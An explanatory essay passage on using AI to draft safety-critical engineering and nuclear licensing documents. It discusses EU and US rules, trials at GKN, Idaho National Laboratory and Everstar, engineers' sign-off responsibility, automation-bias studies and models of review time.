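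The draft contains no example of a design tool, so the exclusion of such tools is an inference. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared.

Articles 11 and 12 don't apply directly even to much of the AI inside safety-critical products. Aircraft, cars and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery are in a part of Annex I that leaves such requirements to each sector's own laws. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production from the critical infrastructure category.

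The high-risk category is narrow. An AI that detects heavy objects on a weak bridge can be high-risk because it helps to prevent a collapse. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains that this applies only if a government has designated the organisation using the AI as critical. An AI that helped to calculate the bridge's strength would probably not qualify.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties under the Act, but these cover the model, not the calculations engineers make with it. The duty to keep a file on an AI-drafted calculation therefore comes mainly from existing engineering rules, such as those for US reactors. Annex IV is still a useful checklist for the system description.

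### Can the file become mere paperwork?

A complete file can show that people followed a procedure without showing that the result is safe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and its customer accepted the case anyway.

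AI could make this problem worse. A long, careful document used to be some evidence that someone had spent time thinking about the design, but a language model can now write one in minutes. There is also little evidence on which kinds of documentation prevent harm. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that a clear structure exposes missing evidence. In the bracket's assurance case, a reader can quickly see that a checklist is the only support for the claim about load cases. The same weakness would be much easier to miss in a 60-page report that never states the claim.

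This is a good reason to prefer a structured case to a long narrative, but the structure doesn't ensure that the evidence supports the claim. In one of Zhao's examples, a question-answering system counts as "truthful" if its data are certified and its search usually finds the right passages. A system could meet both conditions and still give answers that contradict those passages, such as describing low-enriched reactor fuel as highly enriched.

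The Nimrod case also shows that recording a gap is useless unless someone with the authority to reject the safety case acts on it. A firm can test its auditors by giving them copies of old files with planted errors, such as a room-temperature strength for a part that runs hot. If the auditors confirm that every form is complete but miss the wrong strength, they are checking the paperwork without checking the engineering.

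### Secrets and export controls

A detailed log is more useful to an auditor than a sparse one, but it also does more damage if it leaks. It can contain design data, passages from confidential manuals and a supplier's hidden instructions to the model. Under the US ITAR rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even if the data never leaves the United States. A foreign auditor may therefore be unable to read the log without a licence, and the firm may not be allowed to send it to an overseas AI supplier to investigate a fault.

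To judge the bracket report, an auditor needs the sources, the script and the checks, but not the model's weights or training data. If the firm skipped checks because it trusted the model, the auditor needs more information from the supplier. Independent checking therefore reduces the conflict over trade secrets, but it doesn't help with export-controlled design data.

For controlled data, the firm can let an authorised auditor read the full file on its premises and give other parties only the conclusions. It can also give them hashes to check the file against later. Hashing a short secret on its own doesn't hide it. If the secret is a load of 8,000 N, someone could hash every whole number up to 100,000 in under a second and find the match. The firm should add a long random value to the data before hashing and keep that value secret until it needs to prove what the file contained.

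The law gives the firm some access to a supplier's information, but mainly for high-risk systems. If the firm turns a supplier's system into a high-risk one, the amended EU AI Act requires the supplier to provide documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing. Suppliers can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not make this change.

A firm that uses AI only to draft engineering work therefore has to negotiate access in its contract. The contract should require notice of changes and known faults, let an independent auditor examine confidential material after an accident, and include a way to settle disputes over what the auditor can see. One precedent is the amended Act, which lets companies under investigation by the EU's AI Office see its file under negotiated terms that protect business secrets. If the parties can't agree, the office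 sets the terms. In a private contract, an independent expert could set them.

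## What happened when AI was tried on aerospace and nuclear work?

At GKN Aerospace, an AI agent prepared the loads for a stress analysis correctly in all ten runs, even though the input files had changed in ways that would have broken an ordinary script. At Idaho National Laboratory, an AI tool drafted a chapter of a reactor safety document and gave a leak limit almost twice the correct value. The US Department of Energy and the start-up Everstar used AI to draft 208 pages of a reactor licence application in a day.

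### How the GKN agent divides the work

GKN makes components for jet engines designed by other companies. The engine maker usually owns the model of the whole engine and sends GKN the loads on its part. GKN's engineers then check that the part is strong enough. In this trial the part was a turbine rear structure, the frame at the back of the engine. A neighbouring component had been redesigned, so the engine maker sent new loads. The part's geometry and the analysis method stayed the same.

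Engineers often write scripts for repetitive work like this, but a script breaks when a file arrives in a different form. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues describe two common responses. A firm can add rules to cover more situations, which makes the script more complicated and gives it new ways to fail. Or it can rely on experts to adapt the work each time, which is slow and leaves the firm vulnerable when those experts are away.

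Their design, DUCTILE, has a language model do the adapting by planning the work and writing the scripts, and leaves the engineering calculations to verified tools. The agent fetches the procedure from a document server for each job instead of keeping company methods in its standing instructions, so an auditor can see which revision of the procedure it used.

This division is the central item among twelve requirements that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues drew from earlier research and guidance. Several others make the division easier to supervise:

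- Engineers and auditors must be able to inspect the prompts, plans, tool calls and intermediate files.
- A run must be reproducible, or at least someone must be able to find the cause of any difference.
- Engineers must be able to read the agent's code and run it themselves.
- The agent must cope with routine changes in formats, units and names without modifying the verified tools.
- Engineers must review the plan and sign off the output.

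Because of the inspection requirements, the team rejected commercial no-code products that connect language models to engineering software. A firm can't adapt such a product itself, so the product could become another point of failure.

Planning and calculation were not fully separate, because the agent's own script converted the units and multiplied the forces by a correction factor. Nobody had verified that script in advance. However, an engineer can read the script, and it gives the same result every time, so it is much easier to check than a number the model generates directly. A firm could also move unit conversion into a verified tool that rejects any load without a declared unit.

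### Four changed inputs

The new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways.

| Change | Effect on an unmodified script |
|---|---|
| Loads in a YAML file instead of JSON, another text format | The script can't read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | Silent error |
| Points on the part labelled right and left instead of starboard and port | The stress analysis fails later |
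| A 1.04 correction factor on all forces along one axis | Silent error |

The file format and label errors would stop the analysis, which would waste time, but someone would notice. The other two errors could go unnoticed because the analysis would still produce a complete set of plausible results.

Of the two silent errors, the smaller is probably harder to spot. One output shows where the new loads exceed those from the previous analysis. Suppose the old force at some point was 10,000 N and the new one, before correction, is 9,800 N. The file would list the new force as about 2,203 pounds-force. A script that read this figure as newtons would show a drop of 78%, which an experienced engineer would probably question. A script that converted the units but left out the correction would report 9,800 N and no exceedance, even though the true force, 9,800 × 1.04 = 10,192 N, is higher than the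 old one.

The agent had to notice three of the changes in the files, but it was given the correction factor in the task description. The trial therefore shows that the agent could find an instruction and apply it. If the engine maker had sent the factor in an email that nobody passed on, the agent could not have known about it.

### Two engineers and ten runs

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues gave two GKN engineers the same task. The first already knew how to work with AI agents and asked for a plan. The agent read the task description, the procedure, the previous analysis and the new files, then proposed seven steps to handle all four changes. The engineer approved the plan and let the agent write and run a script. The script produced six input files for the stress solver, a summary of the most severe loads and the comparison with the previous analysis. The engineer then inspected the script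 and the files.

The second engineer had no experience with agents and asked for one step at a time. This engineer had the agent read the inputs and process a single load case, and checked each result before continuing. Both engineers got the same output.

The first engineer could catch a misunderstanding in the plan, before the agent had calculated anything, or in the finished files. The second could catch it at each step and also learned how the loads tool behaved. The trial can't show which approach is safer, because the agent made no mistakes. The team did not measure how long either approach took or compare either one with doing the job without AI.

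The team then ran the agent ten more times on the same task. They used the first engineer's output as the correct answer, after one of the company's experts had checked it independently. A conventional program compared the final loads with this reference, and a language model judged whether the script had handled all four changes. All ten runs passed both checks, but ten passes are only enough to show a reliability of at least 74% at 95% confidence.

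Claude Opus 4.6 both ran the agent and acted as judge, so the judge could share the agent's misconceptions. The expert agreed with all ten of the judge's verdicts, but every run was correct, so this agreement doesn't show that the judge would have recognised a wrong script. The comparison of loads is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a language model.

The reference answer also came from a run of the agent. If the agent had misread the procedure and the expert had missed it, later runs with the same misreading would have passed. The expert's check makes this unlikely, but a reference calculated without the agent would have ruled it out more convincingly.

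Pradas-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that their test covered only two engineers, one model and one task. The approach also needs good written procedures. While building the system, the team had to add steps that GKN's procedures left out because experienced engineers took them for granted. Another firm that connects an agent to its existing manuals may get worse results. The lead researcher works for GKN, but the team has published the case, tools and transcripts so that others can repeat the work.

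### A reactor safety chapter drafted with GPT-4o

The Idaho trial covered work with no single correct output. The laboratory has converted the containment building of an old experimental reactor into DOME, a test site for reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. Sinha Roy and colleagues used a pre-release Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME. The chapter describes the plant and summarizes the safety case. The team assumed that the site would host a hypothetical, generic high-temperature gas reactor.

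The tool worked from system descriptions, calculation reports, a hazard evaluation and an analysis of how components could fail. The team also connected it to the laboratory's engineering database. Separate AI agents coordinated the work, searched the sources, wrote the text and reviewed it. They all used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had released in May 2024 and Microsoft's government cloud was about to retire.

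The team evaluated the tool by comparing one section with versions by two newer models, varying the search settings, and asking nuclear safety analysts to review the chapter. For the comparison, ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same prompt for a section on the plant's major structures. The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
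|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The containment building must not leak more than 5,500 cubic centimetres of gas per second when it is sealed and pressurised to 10 psi above the air outside. Both newer models gave this limit correctly, but the Microsoft tool's draft gave 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the source documents. Under the draft's limit, a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would wrongly pass.

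ChatGPT's draft left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become abnormal. It still scored 5 for factual correctness because the omission counted under technical semantics. A reader who looked only at factual correctness could think the draft needed no more work. ChatGPT scored lower than the older model on traceability because it listed its sources without linking them to individual claims. The Microsoft tool named documents in the text but supplied no reference list. Claude cited the document and section for each technical detail.

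The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The Microsoft tool gave GPT-4o only the passages its search found, and its indexing component couldn't process tables or images. If a limit appears only in a table, a newer model in the same tool might never receive it. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect an upgrade to GPT-5.1 to improve the results, which seems likely, but they had not tested it. The scores also cover only one section of one chapter.

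### Invention or omission?

The tests of the search settings suggest that reducing one kind of error can increase another. When the team required retrieved passages to match the request by at least 20%, the draft included features common at nuclear plants, such as a secondary control centre, that had no clear basis in the project's documents. At 100%, the draft stayed close to its sources but left out the wind and snow loads that it had included at the normal setting of 80%.

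Passage length also affected the drafts. With 300-token passages, the draft described the reactor building in depth but neglected the other structures. With 2,400-token passages, it repeated its description of the reactor building almost word for word. The team judged these drafts by reading them. It reports repeating only one of the five sets of tests, three times for each setting. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the same prompt can produce different text.

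A firm can't choose the best setting by how well the output reads, because a fluent paragraph can include an invented control centre or omit a snow load.

### What the experts found

The safety analysts judged the full chapter incomplete but usable as a starting point. They found it too wordy, with too much detail in sections meant to be overviews. The tool defined the same acronyms repeatedly and used inconsistent numbering. It also left instructions and parts of the AI agents' conversations in the finished text.

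The analysts' most serious comments were about the reactor itself. The chapter described a boric acid control system and an emergency core cooling system. Both are common in water-cooled reactors, but neither was part of this design's safety case. The analysts also objected to the stated power of 600 megawatts, which is 30 times what the DOME site can host. One analyst suggested that the tool had generalised from larger reactors of the same type.

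A safety document that describes systems a reactor doesn't have is dangerous because the rest of the analysis may rely on them. For example, if the analysis in a later chapter included emergency cooling that the plant lacks, the results could show a safe outcome for a loss-of-coolant accident that the plant couldn't control.

Some of the faults had causes other than the model. The hypothetical design had no final values for several important parameters, so the tool couldn't report them. The team wrote the prompts without the analysts' help. A length limit sometimes cut off the agents' conversations before they had finished, and the feature meant to check the whole document for consistency did not work. But the tool did include a reviewing agent, which failed to keep the invented systems from reaching the analysts.

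Sinha Roy and colleagues report that, by the analysts' estimate, the draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed the analysts turning the draft into an acceptable chapter, or another team writing one without AI. The report mostly presents the figure as an expectation but once calls it a "demonstrated" reduction. It is also unclear how much checking the estimate includes. An editor can fix repeated acronyms quickly, but after finding one invented limit, a careful reviewer would want to trace every other number.

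Sinha Roy and colleagues originally planned a more demanding trial. Experts who had not worked on the approved DOME safety analysis would compare it with the AI's draft, using a checklist that included the time taken. Department of Energy staff would then carry out a mock review, and the trial would count as a success if the draft met the department's acceptance criteria.

The February trial used a newer template, so the team had no approved document to compare with the draft section by section, and its three evaluations did not include a mock review. The analysts' verdict therefore supports using the tool for first drafts, but it doesn't show that the finished document would satisfy a regulator or take half as long to produce.

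### 208 pages in a day

A month later, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor into part of a licence application to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Gordian generated 208 pages in one day, work that the department says would typically take a team four to six weeks.

According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the document was chapter 5 of an application. Experts wrote detailed instructions for each step, telling the AI to state only what it could cite and to check its own work. The tool also flagged missing information and inconsistencies between sources, which is useful because preliminary safety documents are always incomplete.

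There is little evidence on the quality of the output. One expert reviewed it for accuracy, gaps, consistency and writing. The department praised its quality and rigour in an announcement that gave no count of errors and was published by an organisation that had taken part in the project. The expert's view was more modest, according to a department spokesperson, who told Nuclear News that the document matched what one would expect of "Revision 0", a first issue that others will correct.

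The spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. For example, a reactor's gas might normally run at 700 to 750 °C, with a safety limit of 850 °C. A draft that gave 850 °C as the top of the operating range would remove the margin that gives operators time to react. Checking that each number has a citation would not catch this mistake, because 850 °C would appear in the source documents.

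The one-day figure covers generating the document but not the expert's later evaluation. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes tracing the claims on each page, 208 pages would take 52 hours, or six and a half working days. This would still be much faster than having a team draft the document in four to six weeks, and the team's draft would need a review too. But the total time saved depends on how many corrections the AI draft needs, which the department has not published.

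### The planned AI reviewer and its critics

The Department of Energy plans to add a reviewing agent that will compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance to confirm they are ready to submit. The team is also developing a system that will give Gordian's work a confidence grade. The department says experts will continue to validate the results.

A check against guidance can find a missing topic or a section in the wrong format, but it can find a wrong leak limit only if the agent also has the design documents and compares the values. The Idaho result is a reason for caution here, although that tool's reviewing agent used a much older model.

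The essay *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* makes a broader criticism. It accepts that Gordian is probably a well-designed tool with a narrow purpose and that the human review is real work, but objects that outsiders have no formal way to confirm this because nobody has declared what the AI can access, what it remembers or what happens if its logging fails.

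The essay compares this with how the industry tracks nuclear material. If inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material has been, work stops until they have accounted for all of it. The essay finds no equivalent rule for the AI that writes licensing documents. It predicts that an NRC reviewer will eventually ask which model version wrote a section, whether the tool's configuration has changed since, and whether anyone can independently verify the reviewing agent's results.

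These questions are reasonable, and the public announcement doesn't address any of them. But Everstar and the laboratories may have the answers in their own records, so the essay shows that information wasn't disclosed, not that control was lacking. It proposes a formal account of every AI agent that someone creates, copies or retires, which would suit autonomous systems better than a drafting tool. For a licence application, it is more important that each claim can be traced to the right source and that a named person has checked it.

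### Has the regulator responded?

The NRC does not seem to have published an assessment of either nuclear trial. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC as a collaborator on the Everstar project, but the Department of Energy's announcement does not list it. Even if the NRC took part, that would not mean it had accepted the document.

The regulator has heard about this work directly. According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, speakers from Idaho National Laboratory and Everstar presented at its symposium on 12 March 2026, two weeks before the department's announcement. A workshop planned for September was to include an update on AI regulation, but most sessions on the published agenda were blank.

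The NRC generally considers its existing rules mostly adequate. In 2024 it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and found that only certain areas needed clarification, according to an NRC page last updated in November 2026. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes the status of an NRC group that was considering new AI guidance. For now, an AI-drafted application appears to face the same requirements as any other.

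A later rule makes the kind of conversion Everstar demonstrated more valuable. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that on 22 October the agency decided to let applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy and the Department of War (see also Patel, 2026). Applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

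Identifying those differences is likely to be the hardest part to delegate to AI. The Idaho tool had trouble distinguishing one small reactor from larger reactors of the same general type. Similarly, a tool that converts a demonstration reactor's documents could carry over a statement that is true of the demonstration reactor but false for the commercial plant, even if it cites the source accurately.

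The NRC also uses AI for its own work. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports comments by Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer. According to FedScoop, another NRC official told a symposium that experts always validate what the AI produces.

Some researchers want to automate the exchanges between applicants and the regulator. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of interactions involved no issue that would block approval. Dave proposes AI agents as intermediaries for these routine exchanges and estimates that a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale, an earlier design. The estimate is not based on a completed licensing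 case. If similar models draft an application, answer questions about it and help to review it, an error they share could get through more than one stage.

### What caught the errors?

At GKN, the AI found problems in files that people had prepared, whereas in the nuclear trials the AI introduced problems itself. People found most of the publicly known problems from those trials. The table shows what caught each problem and whether a conventional program could have caught it.

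| Problem | What caught it | Could a conventional program catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial units at GKN | The agent, on reading the files | Yes, if the file states its units |
| 1.04 factor at GKN | The agent, from the task description | Only if someone entered the factor |
| Wrong leak limit at Idaho | The team, from the design document | Yes, if a database holds the limit |
| Invented safety systems at Idaho | Nuclear safety analysts | Yes, with a list of the plant's systems |
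| Protection system missing from ChatGPT's draft | The team, when comparing drafts | Yes, with the same list |
| Limits confused with operating ranges by Gordian | Probably the expert reviewer | Only if the data label each value |

The GKN design separates planning from calculation, and a similar separation would help with safety documents. Most of the numbers in the Idaho chapter only had to be copied, so a conventional program could insert the leak limit from the engineering database while the language model wrote the surrounding sentence. The model could still choose the wrong record, but it could no longer change 5,500 to 10,500. Another program could compare every system named in the draft with the plant's official list, which would flag both the boric acid control and the missing protection system.

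These checks would leave the analysts to answer the questions that require their knowledge, such as whether the official list is complete or whether a limit makes sense for this reactor. The checks would also need a well-kept database, for much the same reason that GKN's agent needed complete written procedures.

### Would a newer model be enough?

The trials differ in too many ways to show whether GKN's better result came from its design or its model. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly two years newer than GPT-4o and had a narrower task, with a correct answer that software could check. To separate these effects, someone would have to run an older model in the GKN system and a newer one in the Idaho tool.

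A newer model would almost certainly have avoided some of Idaho's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received full marks on the section it wrote, and much stronger models have appeared since. Errors such as leftover instructions, invented cooling systems and a stated power 30 times too high are probably becoming rare.

But the team knew Claude's leak limit was right only because someone had checked it against the design document. With a better model, such a check is less likely to find an error, but reviewers still wouldn't know which checks they could safely skip.

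GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-4o but scored lower for traceability, so a firm can't assume that newer models will be better at linking claims to sources. It has to require those links and test for them separately from accuracy.

The strongest case for relying on newer models is that they can catch errors as well as avoid them. GKN's agent noticed the imperial units before it wrote any code and put them in its plan, where an engineer could confirm them. But only the trial's reference answer showed that the agent had caught everything. A new set of loads would have no reference answer, so the engineer would have to judge from the plan, the script and the output files whether the agent had missed something.

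## Can human review and sign-off carry the responsibility?

An engineer who signs AI-drafted work takes professional responsibility for it, and under current US and Canadian guidance, the engineer can't pass that responsibility to the software. But an engineer can sign work without noticing its errors. In experiments, mostly on doctors, trained professionals often accepted a machine's wrong answers. Sign-off therefore protects the public only if the engineer has the time, information and skill to reject the work when it is wrong.

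### What a signature asserts

In the US, a licensed professional engineer may seal a document only if they were in *responsible charge* of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer takes part from conception to completion and makes the decisions or supervises the people who do. Reviewing documents that others have already prepared is not enough.

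Many US states exempt manufacturers' engineers from licensing, so company procedures and aviation rules, rather than licensing laws, usually require the signatures on a jet engine bracket.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board considered an engineer who used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but only skimmed the plans, in which the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board decided that the report had remained under the engineer's control, although it criticised the engineer for missing citations and for sharing client data without permission. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans.

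The decision on the report seems to conflict with the rule that later review is not enough. The likely explanation is that the engineer had monitored the site for over a year and supplied the information for the draft. The board compared AI to an intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the result and understand it before accepting it.

State boards have added their own conditions. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be able to reproduce an output without AI. This is reasonable for a bracket calculation, but taken literally it would rule out results that are hard to produce and easy to check, such as a 600,000-line machine-checked proof.

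NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, wants engineers to check AI outputs independently and to document methods, sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed this advice on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) but noted that Idaho had not made it law.

Canadian guidance is similar but more detailed. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, requires engineers to verify AI outputs independently and keep auditable records of the tool, its version, its role and the checks. Because engineers usually can't inspect how a language model works, PEGNL expects closer human review to compensate. Engineers can't blame software in disciplinary proceedings.

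The Canadian and US bodies differ on disclosure. PEGNL requires engineers to tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable. NSPE's board found no such duty unless the contract creates one, though it favours openness.

### Responsibility without control

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four senses of responsibility. The table applies them to a bracket that cracks because an AI supplied the room-temperature strength and a checker missed it.

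| Sense | Meaning | In the bracket case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to the outcome | The AI supplied 880 MPa and the checker missed it |
| Role | Having duties that come with a job | The checker had to compare the strength with its source, and the manager had to allow time for this |
| Moral | Having to justify one's conduct | The checker and the manager each have to explain what they did |
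| Legal | Facing compensation claims, court orders or punishment | The firm or an engineer may be liable |

Ryan and colleagues argue that an AI can be responsible only in the causal sense, because it has no agency. They also distinguish having to answer for something from deserving blame. A checker who followed a sound procedure may be able to justify what they did. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains that causing harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability or moral responsibility, so an investigator can ask how a checker missed an error without assuming the checker was at fault.

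Ryan and colleagues worry that the person nearest the AI can become a *liability sink*, someone who absorbs the blame for outputs they didn't create and may not have understood well enough to correct. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, lost track of her path each time and warned the safety driver late. The driver was distracted and intervened too late. Uber had underestimated how much drivers relax when automation seems to work, and had not monitored the driver's attention. Prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver was held criminally liable for endangerment.

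The paper deals with AI built into products, so it applies to engineering review only by analogy. A checker has hours or days instead of seconds and can refuse to sign. But a firm that gives a checker one afternoon for a 208-page document takes away much of that control. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology similarly criticizes AI laws for requiring a human overseer without ensuring that the overseer can oversee.

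### How often do professionals accept a wrong answer?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in AI advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. It took place in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included evaluating outputs critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%.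 The difference was 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

If the three flawed cases accounted for the entire loss, the average loss on each was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

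The effect can also be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers who had little reason to check carefully. Some experts make the opposite mistake and trust algorithms too little. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted algorithmic advice even when they knew it was more accurate than their own judgement.

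There seems to be no published trial of practising design engineers checking AI calculations. The nearest evidence on working engineers comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment in which software engineers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-generated but didn't review it more thoroughly. A warning label alone may therefore slow reviewers down without helping them catch more errors.

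The nearest evidence on engineering calculations comes from a Georgia Tech exam, described in *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025), in which 30 students looked for three errors in a circuit design by OpenAI's o1. Most of the arithmetic was right, but the main error was in the method. The model made the circuit work perfectly at the two extremes of the load range, when tuning it for two points inside the range would have halved the worst mismatch. Eleven students found all three errors and seven found none.

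In an earlier class, GPT-4 had made nearly a dozen mistakes on a similar problem, many of them more obvious, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. This suggests that a better model's remaining errors can be harder to find, although the comparison was not controlled because the students and problems were different.

### Fewer errors can leave more behind

Suppose an AI-drafted document contains N claims, a share e of them are wrong, and the reviewer detects a share d of the wrong ones. The expected number of errors left after review is

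N × e × (1 − d)

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Older AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500 | 500 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Errors before review | 10 | 5 |
| Share the reviewer detects | 80% | 50% |
| Errors left after review | 2 | 2.5 |

The more accurate AI makes half as many errors, but the finished document is slightly worse because the reviewer misses a larger share of them. The firm benefits from the more accurate AI only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of its errors.

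Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, because the obvious errors disappear first. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the eight best open-weight models failed to produce a working mechanical simulation on an average of 9.9% of tasks. On another 17.1%, they produced one that ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. If a later model fixed only the simulations that didn't run, its error rate would fall from 27% to 17.1%, but all the remaining errors would be hard to detect.

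Detection could also fall because reviewers check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. Suppose a draft has a probability q of containing one important error, and finding that error takes κ minutes on average. After V minutes of checking, the probability that an undetected error remains is q × e^(−V/κ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the error rate. A missed error costs c minutes of work later, while one found in review costs only R minutes to repair. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the probability of an undetected error falls to

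κ / (c − R)

This limit doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the limit is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should check for about 12 minutes. If 2% do, about four minutes are enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review, so a better AI saves review time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate drops below the limit.

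In this model, overconfidence wastes more time than it saves. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft. But the extra errors that get through lead to a loss of about 46 minutes, so the net loss is about 34.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs. When given the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Human reviewers may behave differently. The model also assumes that a longer search will eventually find any error, which isn't true if the reviewer shares the AI's misconception.

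Nobody has good figures for d in engineering. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study of AI-written medical notes, in which clinicians working unaided identified errors in 6.2% of notes and the vendor's automated reviewer identified errors in 24.4%. The vendor has an interest in that result, but if its reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes.

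### When does AI save time?

An AI system saves time on a task only if

AI production time + checking time < manual production time + its normal check

Production time includes writing prompts and waiting, and checking time includes correcting errors. The finished work also has to be at least as good, or someone will lose the saved time later. The Idaho analysts' estimate of a 50% saving doesn't establish a net saving, because nobody timed both sides of the comparison.

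In an illustrative case, the 500-claim document discussed earlier takes an engineer 20 hours to write by hand and a colleague five hours to check, for a total of 25 hours. The AI version takes two hours to set up and correct. If the reviewer needs three minutes to find and read the source for each claim, checking takes 25 hours and the total is 27, two hours more than the manual version. If each claim links to the exact passage and the reviewer needs only 30 seconds per claim, checking takes about four hours and the total falls to about six.

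Marking changes makes a revised document easier to review. If the AI marks the 20 claims it changed, the reviewer can check them in ten minutes. But the marks don't show what the AI should have changed and didn't. To find a stress figure that wasn't updated after the load increased, the reviewer needs traceable links from the load to every result that depends on it.

Easier checking can also reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which an AI's explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. Other studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. A reviewer can check a link to a table row, but a fluent paragraph of reasoning may only be persuasive. In Lijo's model, faster checking reduces the number of errors that get through, while higher accuracy alone often doesn't.

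Checking time also limits how much AI can speed up work. If checking takes a quarter of the time of manual work, even an instant and perfect AI can't make the work more than four times faster. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks. OpenAI had announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With an expert reviewing every output and redoing the failures, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Newer models should need less rework, but review time alone would have capped GPT-5's speedup at 3.6 times.

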